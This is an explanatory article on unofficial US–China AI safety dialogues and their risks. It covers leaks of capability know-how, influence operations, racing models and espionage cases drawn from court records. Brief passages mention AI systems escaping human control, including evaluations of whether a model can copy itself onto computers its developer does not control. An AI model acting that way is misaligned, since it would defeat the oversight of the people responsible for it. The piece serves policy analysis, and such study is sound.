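# Risks of unofficial AI safety channels: espionage, influence operations and mixed signals

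## What unofficial AI safety talks are and why they arouse suspicion

Unofficial AI safety talks are private meetings where scientists, former officials and policy researchers from rival countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Meetings between Americans and Chinese draw the most attention and worry, because companies in those two countries build the most powerful AI systems. The dangers they discuss include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Supporters see the meetings as an easy way for two distrustful countries to learn how the other thinks. Critics suspect that they leak secrets, serve the Chinese state or muddle American diplomacy.

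Diplomats sort contact between countries into tracks, according to whom the participants represent. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks among people who do not represent their governments, though some may have close ties to them. Track 1.5 talks include some serving officials, who take part in a personal capacity. An unofficial channel is any recurring Track 1.5 or Track 2 contact between rival states.

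The line between official and unofficial talks is less clear in practice than the labels suggest. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that a Track 2 participant can keep close professional contacts in government. The important thing is that everyone present understands that the participant is speaking personally. Much of the suspicion arises because outsiders can't easily verify this.

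### What happens at a meeting

NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that the convener is often a think tank or a university. The convener chooses the guests and the location and raises the money. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to take money from non-partisan sources, so that neither side has reason to think the meeting is biased, and to consider a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. But some talks take place in China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.

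Who attends depends on the subject. The meetings that Guest and colleagues had in mind consist mainly of people with a technical background in AI, and concentrate on "misaligned" systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Talks on military AI draw people like Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general. Facilitators steer the discussion, translators assist, and participants sometimes split into smaller groups to work on a point the full group could not resolve. Many such meetings follow some version of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended.

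Afterwards the organizers may publish a readout (a short account of the meeting), a statement signed by participants, or nothing. Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly because they "don't feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public". But this privacy also means that outsiders cannot check what happened. Nearly everything the public knows about these talks comes from the people who run or attend them, and those people have reason to think well of the talks.

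### The main channels between the United States and China

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most public series of these talks. Senior AI scientists from China and the West meet and sign joint statements. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons. The series began in Oxford in 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai, where its partner was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The host is the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organization FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Signatories include Andrew Yao,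 a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also heads the Qi Zhi Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold posts at Canadian universities. IDAIS therefore extends beyond the US and China, although both critics and supporters tend to discuss it as a US–China channel.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Former US officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass take part on the American side, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is Edelman's Chinese counterpart. Edelman and Xiao shared a stage at a United Nations conference. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded there, Edelman described the dialogue's context as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

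In September 2026, NPR described a looser network beyond these two. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that has organized exchanges since the "ping-pong diplomacy" of 1972, runs several Track 2 discussions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, also runs some, including a broad dialogue on economics that covers AI. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in that dialogue, said such talks can buy time and lay groundwork, but only with some support from both governments.

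AI also comes up in Track 1.5 meetings with a much wider agenda. On August 25, 2026, about 40 Chinese and American participants met in Beijing for the third round of one such dialogue, and the program included AI, trade, healthcare and food security, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Asia Society, an American nonprofit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee hosted the meeting.

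### Chinese participants usually stand closer to their government

One host is a private society and the other is an organ of the ruling party. The guest list was similarly lopsided. Xinhua listed personnel from Chinese government departments and local governments alongside scholars, while for the United States it listed "strategic and business community figures" and named no serving official. The head of the Party department gave a keynote speech.

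Most of these meetings have the same imbalance, though it is usually less obvious. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have, on average, closer government connections than their American counterparts, for two reasons. The Chinese government probably has more political influence over Chinese universities and companies than the US government has over American ones. It also seemed more involved in building advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, then one of the leading developers, was a quasi-governmental body that received money from both the central government and the city of Beijing, and it arguably had no American equivalent.

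As a result, a Chinese scholar at these talks may be unable to say certain things, and an American listener may take what the scholar does say as official policy. In an essay published in May 2026, for example, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favored exchanges with the United States on incident reporting and on methods for testing AI models, but wrote that China would not accept being drawn into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article that collected such essays, cautions that they do not reflect official policy, though they help shape the debate in China. A reader in Washington could not tell from Cai's sentence whether it was a scholar's forecast, a personal opinion or a message from Beijing.

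The asymmetry between Chinese and American participants' closeness to the state is real, but it is an average, and Guest and colleagues offered it as an expectation, without counting actual participants. Some American participants have also been close to power. Edelman and Hass have both served in government, Shanahan was a general, and Sarah Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee, was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their state than the Americans were, and Guest and colleagues did not think Chinese participants should be excluded for this reason. Closeness to the state is also part of why these people are worth meeting, since a participant without contacts in Beijing could not pass anything on to the government there.

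### Official talks since 2024

For most of the period in which these channels grew, the two governments were barely discussing AI risk with each other. The official record is short:

- May 2024: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government-to-government talks on AI. Hass, speaking in the Brookings podcast, called the meeting "shambolic", because the two delegations had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
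- May 2024 to May 2026: The governments held no further formal talks on AI risk.
- May 13–15, 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that it could start within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm.
- September 20, 2026: Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, declared the dialogue established and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue had taken place within that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).
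- September 23–25, 2026: Xi visited Washington, and both governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

Even the September announcements differed slightly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and that the dialogue would next meet by November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used the term "artificial intelligence" throughout and put the next round in November. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

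Since then the presidents have met once more, in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent previewed the meeting nine days earlier in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the same nonprofit that runs Track 2 talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the official dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. After Shenzhen he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's vaguer account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention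 the military. Neither account refers to a separate November session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Three fears, put as questions

Supporters of the talks have described the dangers themselves. Guest and colleagues devoted a chapter of their guide to how a dialogue could do harm, and one of them, Fynn Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS. Fears about the talks, like hopes for them, should be stated as claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

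A dialogue could pass on know-how for building stronger AI systems, which is called capability transfer. It could also accidentally reveal how advanced a company's systems are, or where they are weak, which is called capability disclosure. Guest and colleagues worried mainly about know-how, since its spread could speed up the race at the frontier and put dangerous systems in more hands. The best evidence would be a documented case in which a rival learned something new at a meeting. The risk also depends on how much a dialogue adds to what a determined rival can get by other routes. One such route is "distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. It requires access to that model but no conversation with anyone. On September 8, 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling leading American models, a charge China called groundless.

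One suspicion is that unofficial talks serve a state's influence operations, meaning organized and at least partly concealed state efforts to shape another country's opinion or policy. The August meeting in Beijing shows why. Xinhua reported that "both sides" wished to build on the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries, which is Xi's own formula, so American guests appeared in state media endorsing a Chinese slogan. They may not have chosen those words, however, and the Party was openly the host. Talks can also influence Beijing. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy. To tell an influence operation from an ordinary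 exchange of views, one would need to know who picked the participants, who paid, who drafted the text, what they hid, and whether anyone's policy changed as a result.

Unofficial talks could confuse official bargaining. Guest and colleagues warned that officials might see a dialogue as an unauthorized attempt to influence foreign policy, but some talks that look unauthorized have government backing. Beran told NPR that after China cut off military talks in 2022, the Biden administration used Track 2 meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then took the results into formal negotiations. A Chinese listener at one of those meetings had to guess which American remarks came from the White House and which came from the speaker alone. Edelman counts it as a strength of Track 2 that governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome, but deniability also makes the guessing hard. Evidence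 of harm would be a case in which a government misread a private opinion as an offer, or held out for better terms because a private visitor had hinted at them. Any such harm should be compared with the confusion governments cause on their own, as Washington and Beijing did with their differing accounts of Shenzhen.

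## How safety discussions can reveal sensitive technical information

A participant in a technical meeting can unintentionally reveal secrets just by answering a question well. Recruitment by intelligence services and theft of data from phones and laptops are separate dangers, because they depend on who attends and what they carry. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to identify which subjects Americans and Chinese could discuss without leaking anything important. Its analysis is based on how a leak could happen, and it cites no case in which a dialogue had caused one.

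### From an agenda item to a harm

Guest and Williams worried about both capability transfer, which they called "proliferation", and capability disclosure. Their concern covered offensive systems and dual-use ones, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both beneficial and harmful ones. They counted a revelation as disclosure only if it went against a government's wishes.

A transfer of sensitive information could begin with a harmless-sounding agenda item such as "making AI systems follow instructions reliably". An American researcher describes an unpublished training method that solves a problem the Chinese participants also have. One of them passes it on to a developer at home, whose next model follows instructions better. This makes the model safer, but also better at whatever people ask of it, including writing code for cyberattacks. The rival could use the model as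 a weapon or gain from it economically. A narrower gap between the leading developers might also tempt both to cut corners on safety.

Participants can reveal sensitive information without discussing technical details. For example, if a meeting is about which AI risks regulators should address first, and participants close to one American company keep returning to biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company has an unreleased model with alarming skill in biology. Similarly, if listeners learn that a developer has suddenly tightened its security or begun testing for a particular danger, they may infer that its latest model made this necessary. Some participants may also reveal such information deliberately because they believe openness builds trust.

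A rival that learns from safety discussions that a country excels at AI-based cyber defense can invest in better attacks or compete in another field. If it learns that the AI in a power grid fails under unusual conditions, it can target that weakness. A government that is more certain of what its opponent can do may also act more boldly.

Keeping to published research prevents most transfer of technical information, but speakers can still reveal information through which papers they dwell on. Guest and Williams pointed out that developers already make much public by publishing research, presenting it at conferences and comparing their systems on public benchmarks. The danger at a meeting therefore comes from what participants know but have not published, which varies greatly between, for example, a law professor and an engineer at a leading AI company.

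### Why safety and capability knowledge overlap

Discussing only safety is an imperfect precaution, because many methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful. Researchers call these side effects "capabilities externalities".

The standard example of safety research that has other uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher on those predictions. Getting an AI system to do what people want is a safety goal, but it also makes the system a better product and a better tool for a hacker or an army.

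The basic method of training models with human feedback has been public since Paul Christiano and colleagues published it in 2017, so a participant who explained it today would reveal nothing new. Unpublished practical detail is more sensitive. Guest and Williams listed techniques for improving the feedback that people give during training among the insights that make systems both safer and more capable. They also noted that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings, seems to have helped other researchers build models that can handle longer texts.

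Some safety research would help a rival much less. Guest and Williams recommended multi-agent safety, which is meant to prevent trouble when many AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. They also recommended work on power aversion, which is meant to stop AI systems from acquiring money or influence without being asked, and might even make them less capable. Their third recommendation was anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behavior and can slow a system down with false alarms. A speaker discussing any of these fields could still disclose capabilities by using details of an unreleased system to explain a technique.

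### How four areas of technical cooperation compare

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, made a more systematic comparison. They considered research cooperation in general, which goes further than conversation and can include writing software together or testing each other's models. They identified four risks:

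- Advancing the global frontier: Joint safety research could make the most powerful AI systems everywhere more capable. A country that wanted to be the only one to benefit would object to this.
- Advancing the rival: A country that is ahead could help its rival to catch up, through the results of the research or through the knowledge and resources it shares along the way.
- Exposing sensitive information: The work could touch on other strategic technology. For example, researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to a country's networks may need to know those networks in detail.
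- Giving openings for harm: A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then rated four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
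| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Shared protocols carry the least risk of leaks because they consist of what everyone already knows. Examples include common standards for reporting AI incidents and criteria for judging companies' safety policies. Partners can agree on these without revealing secrets or giving each other access to AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues warned that states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to promote their own interests, but this could lead to biased rules and poses little risk of leaks.

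Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. They limit what is revealed because checking a claim requires less information than finding something out. An inspector who confirms that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset need not learn anything else about the model. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. Countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

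Developing such checks can still expose secrets. Building one into a chip may require deep knowledge of the chip's design, and an inspector who visits a data center to count its processors may also see how its owner protects it. A partner could also plant a flaw in the verification system to cheat undetected later. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing these systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

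Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software tools, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. The risk is much higher for a shared computing cluster than for general testing software, which carries little risk. The UK AI Safety Institute has made its own testing software, Inspect, public.

Evaluations measure what AI systems can do. To find the upper limit of a system's abilities, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve the system. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

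These ratings are the judgment of 22 researchers, who explained each one but gave no measurements and no rule for telling "minimal" from "moderate". The table is therefore more reliable for ranking the four areas than for judging the size of any risk. Two of the researchers, including one of the two lead authors, worked at the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS, and so had reason to look for safe subjects. But the researchers disclosed the awkward cases, and their explanations are specific enough for a skeptic to dispute.

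In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and it has kept that position since. Much of the knowledge that might leak at a dialogue is already shared in joint publications.

### Where the two countries already agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, chose topics by looking for common ground between the two countries. They did not assess what sensitive information a discussion might reveal. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They marked 430 relevant passages and graded the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

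Agreement was strong on the need for AI systems to be reliable and for users to know how the systems work, as well as on bringing companies, academics and officials together and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on risk assessments.

Subjects that are easier to agree on can be riskier to discuss. Guest and Williams thought that comparing methods of risk assessment would reveal little sensitive information, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries understood risk assessment differently. They have more common ground on testing for dangerous capabilities, but discussing it could reveal much more.

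Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments themselves discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. They wanted talks on technical standards to cover only commercial product safety. For Track 2 meetings, they suggested newer governance ideas, such as registering powerful models or setting rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. This division would keep the most sensitive subjects out of unofficial meetings, although they did not propose it for that reason.

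They also proposed that scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS discuss how AI could make AI safer, for instance by automating evaluations. But a detailed discussion could reveal the same performance-boosting tricks that worried Bucknall and colleagues.

The evidence of common ground is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged this but expected some continuity between administrations.

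### What a five-item agenda could give away

Suppose a Track 2 meeting has the following agenda, ordered roughly from least to most sensitive. The agenda is invented, but most of the risks are drawn from work by Guest and Williams and by Bucknall and colleagues.

1. Company safety frameworks. In these public documents, developers promise certain precautions as their systems grow more powerful. Discussing the texts gives away almost nothing. The danger comes with a follow-up question such as "has your company reached the next level yet?", since any honest answer discloses a capability.

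2. A common definition of an AI incident. Washington and Beijing could use one for their new incident channel. The definition itself is safe to discuss, but the examples may not be. A participant who described an unpublished failure in the AI that runs a water system would be pointing out a target.

3. Checking how much computing power a developer used. Participants can discuss general methods without revealing much. If they turn to particular chips or a particular data center, they could expose hardware designs or security arrangements.

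4. Tests of whether an AI system can escape human control. Such a test might check whether a system can copy itself to a computer that its developer does not control. Guest and Williams favored sharing these tests, because it is hard to see how a rival could turn this ability against another country. But the methods could also help someone build better AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Some findings apply only to systems above a certain level, so a speaker who reports them implies having access to one.

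5. Tests for weapons-related knowledge. Testers deliberately push a model to show what it knows about, for example, making a biological weapon, so explaining the test can mean explaining how to extract that knowledge. They also need expertise in weapons to mark the answers, and that expertise is sensitive in its own right. A good test would even help a developer who wanted a dangerous system, by showing whether it was making progress.

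Participants could still safely discuss part of the last item, such as how independent the testers should be and how much access they need. For every item, the risk of revealing sensitive information depends more on the depth of the discussion than on the item's title. Organizers can screen an agenda but cannot foresee every follow-up question.

Experts have tried to handle even more sensitive subjects by agreeing in advance on what information they may use. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) compiled unclassified knowledge so that Americans and Chinese could discuss cyber threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons. This approach limits the transfer of technical information well, but is less effective at limiting disclosure, because participants can still reveal information through what they choose to emphasize.

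### Does disclosure make a race more dangerous?

Capability disclosure could also calm two rivals or make them compete more recklessly, by showing them where the other side stands. Two mathematical models differ on which effect to expect because their assumptions about luck differ.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

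A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, for teams with different amounts of information. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

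| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

An unofficial dialogue that disclosed capabilities would move the teams from the middle column toward the right-hand one, which makes a disaster more likely in the high-enmity case. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. Once both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes big risks whenever the race is close, even if both teams are strong. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, and only a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety.

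Armstrong and colleagues called the increase in danger from disclosure "the curse of too much information". But by their own formulas, disclosure reduces the risk from 78% to 67% in the lower-enmity case. Guest and Williams left out this exception when they summarized the paper as finding that disclosure increases danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete and luck plays a part. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

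exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a lead produces a win. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit the leader becomes certain to win, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues had studied.

Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. In it, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. When luck matters a lot, skimping on safety gives little advantage, so even close rivals have less reason to do it, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking that risk. In a highly decisive race, two states that discover they are close have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

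Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union publicly proved its ability by launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own program. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not test the model.

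Whether disclosure is dangerous in AI therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues took fast, predictable progress as a sign of high decisiveness. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those forecasts implied, so by Emery-Xu and colleagues' criterion the argument for secrecy has become stronger.

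Neither model describes a Track 2 meeting well. Both assume that each side knows the other's capability either exactly or not at all. At a meeting, one side might disclose a little and the other nothing, and some of what people say might be false. Guest and Williams noted that participants could hint at impressive secret projects that nobody can check, and that security agencies tend to assume the worst. But they also noted that correcting such misperceptions is one of the usual arguments for Track 2. They concluded that the effect on racing was unclear, and the models support this, since a modest change in their assumptions reverses the result. Guest and Williams considered the ordinary national security harms of disclosure a firmer reason for caution.

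Related models examine the gap between rivals, which capability transfer can narrow. In the 2022 analysis *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that lags behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Know-how that helped it catch up could therefore remove a reason for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, also from 2022, considers a deliberate trade in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Such a trade can sometimes reduce the danger, but participants in an unofficial meeting cannot commit their governments to it.

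### Nuclear locks and a failed rocket

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who drew on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization, usually by requiring a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Sharing the designs benefited both countries because an unauthorized explosion on either side could have started a war. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

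This worked because the lock was separate from the bomb, so understanding the lock did not help a Soviet engineer build a better warhead. Some AI safety measures are similarly separate from the model, such as a procedure that requires two people to approve a dangerous action, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is not, because it changes how the whole model behaves.

A later case went badly when the American satellite maker Space Systems/Loral sent China a preliminary report on a rocket failure without an export license. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket had crashed seconds after launch, destroying a communications satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted independent experts to examine China's explanation before they covered more launches, so Loral led a review committee that included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker. Chinese engineers had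 blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The committee, whose preliminary report Loral sent to China, pointed to another part, and further Chinese tests found the fault there.

The engineers were trying to prevent another crash. But rockets that launch satellites have much in common with missiles that carry warheads, so advice that makes one more reliable can help the other. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, concluded that the advice could help China build more reliable missiles. How much it did help remained in dispute.

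The review was commercial work with a written report, so it went much further than a typical Track 2 discussion. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an American engineer helping a Chinese developer find out why its model keeps failing. Such help might prevent an accident, but it would also improve the developer's model.

The State Department pursued both companies for breaking export-control rules. Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, made up of a $14 million fine and $6 million for future compliance. In March 2003 Hughes Electronics and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million. That settlement also covered Hughes's work after another Chinese rocket failure in January 1995, so only part of the combined $52 million relates to the 1996 crash.

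## How intelligence services use conferences and academic contact

A participant who keeps to a safe agenda can still become a target for spies. Intelligence services look for people as well as information, and a conference gives them an easy way to meet foreigners who know something useful. Guest and Williams deliberately left this danger out of their brief on dialogue topics and invited others to study it. Most of the public evidence comes from espionage cases unrelated to AI safety, in which Chinese intelligence officers posed as think-tank staff or recruited an academic.

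### From a first conversation to a request for secrets

Recruitment usually follows a sequence:

1. Spotting: An intelligence officer, or someone helping one, looks for people who have access to valuable information or may gain it later. A conference program that lists names, employers and biographies is a convenient place to start.
2. Assessing: The officer finds out whether a person might cooperate. Debts, a grudge against an employer and a liking for flattery are all promising signs.
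3. Cultivating: The officer builds a friendship through emails, dinners and perhaps an invitation to give a talk abroad.
4. Paying for harmless work: The officer, still posing as a scholar or consultant, pays for a short report on a subject that involves no secrets.
5. Asking for secrets: Once the person is used to the work and the money, the officer asks for something confidential.

The harmless report matters most because it makes the later request easier. The officer learns whether the person will take instructions from a stranger, and the payments leave a record that the officer can later use to threaten the person. An AI researcher might first write 2,000 words on American AI regulation, then add some "industry perspective" to the next report, and only later realize that the client wanted that perspective.

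The person who makes the first contact may not be an intelligence officer. In *Criminal Complaint* (2017), the FBI agent Stephen Green explained that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, also uses helpers who can pose as academics, journalists or business people. Green added that Chinese services prefer to meet their sources in China and will arrange or pay for the travel. But honest conference organizers also pay for speakers' flights, so such an invitation doesn't by itself show that an intelligence service is involved.

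### Kevin Mallory and the Shanghai think tank

Green's affidavit supported the arrest of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who held a Top Secret clearance until he left government in October 2012. In February 2017, a Chinese recruiter contacted Mallory on a social media site, interviewed him by phone and introduced him to a client who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a leading think tank.

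Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April. He told the FBI that he had written two short, unclassified papers on US policy and received $10,000 on the first trip and $15,000 on the second. His contacts encouraged him to find a new job in the US government. On the April trip they gave him a phone for secret messages, and by early May he had used it to send classified documents. In one message he told his contact, "your object is to gain information", and said his own was to get paid.

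Mallory's contacts asked him for secrets within about three months, perhaps because he needed little persuading. He had worked in intelligence and told the FBI he had easily recognized their methods. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, at least two documents reached China, and he had prepared at least three more. One of these documents contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States.

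In June 2018 a jury convicted Mallory on all counts. The judge later threw out the counts of delivering and attempting to deliver defense information because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The conspiracy conviction stood, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Mallory was a former official, like many Track 2 participants. He no longer had a clearance, but he still had documents and old colleagues, and he might have returned to government. His recruitment began online, however, and the think tank's only role was as the employer his contact claimed to have.

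### Dickson Yeo and the talk in Beijing

Dickson Yeo's case is closer to an unofficial dialogue because it began with an academic presentation. The evidence is also unusually firm, since Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* (July 2020).

Yeo, a Singaporean, was studying for a doctorate in public policy when he traveled to Beijing in 2015 and gave a talk on the politics of Southeast Asia. Afterwards, several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese military but kept working for the operatives. He met one contact about 25 times and another 19 or 20 times.

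They wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", at first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. In a hotel room in China, one operative asked him for such information on the US Commerce Department, the trade war and artificial intelligence.

Yeo then started recruiting others. In about 2018 he set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs. He later told investigators that he had received more than 400 résumés, 90% of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site almost every day. His contacts advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

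He paid an American army officer at least $2,000 for a report on how the US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and sent the money to the bank account of the officer's wife. He also paid a State Department employee $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving member of the US cabinet. The employee later worried about losing his pension if the department found out, which shows how even a small paid report can give a recruiter leverage over the person who wrote it.

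In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to tell the army officer that he worked for China and ask for classified information. Law enforcement officers stopped him at the airport and later arrested him, so he never made the request. He pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government and was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

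Yeo lived in the Washington area for about six months in 2019 and attended several think-tank events to meet possible recruits. But the three recruits described in the agreed facts were all people he had found online, two through the networking site and one through the fake job advertisement.

### Think tanks with ties to the Ministry of State Security

Mallory's contact claimed to work at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a plausible employer. Green wrote that the academy was a distinguished academic institution, but also that the MSS's Shanghai bureau used the academy's employees as "spotters and assessors" and that some of the bureau's officers pretended to work there. This was the FBI's assessment, and the jury in Mallory's case did not have to decide whether it was correct. If it is, a foreign visitor to the academy could meet an ordinary scholar, a scholar who reports to the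 MSS or an MSS officer posing as an employee.

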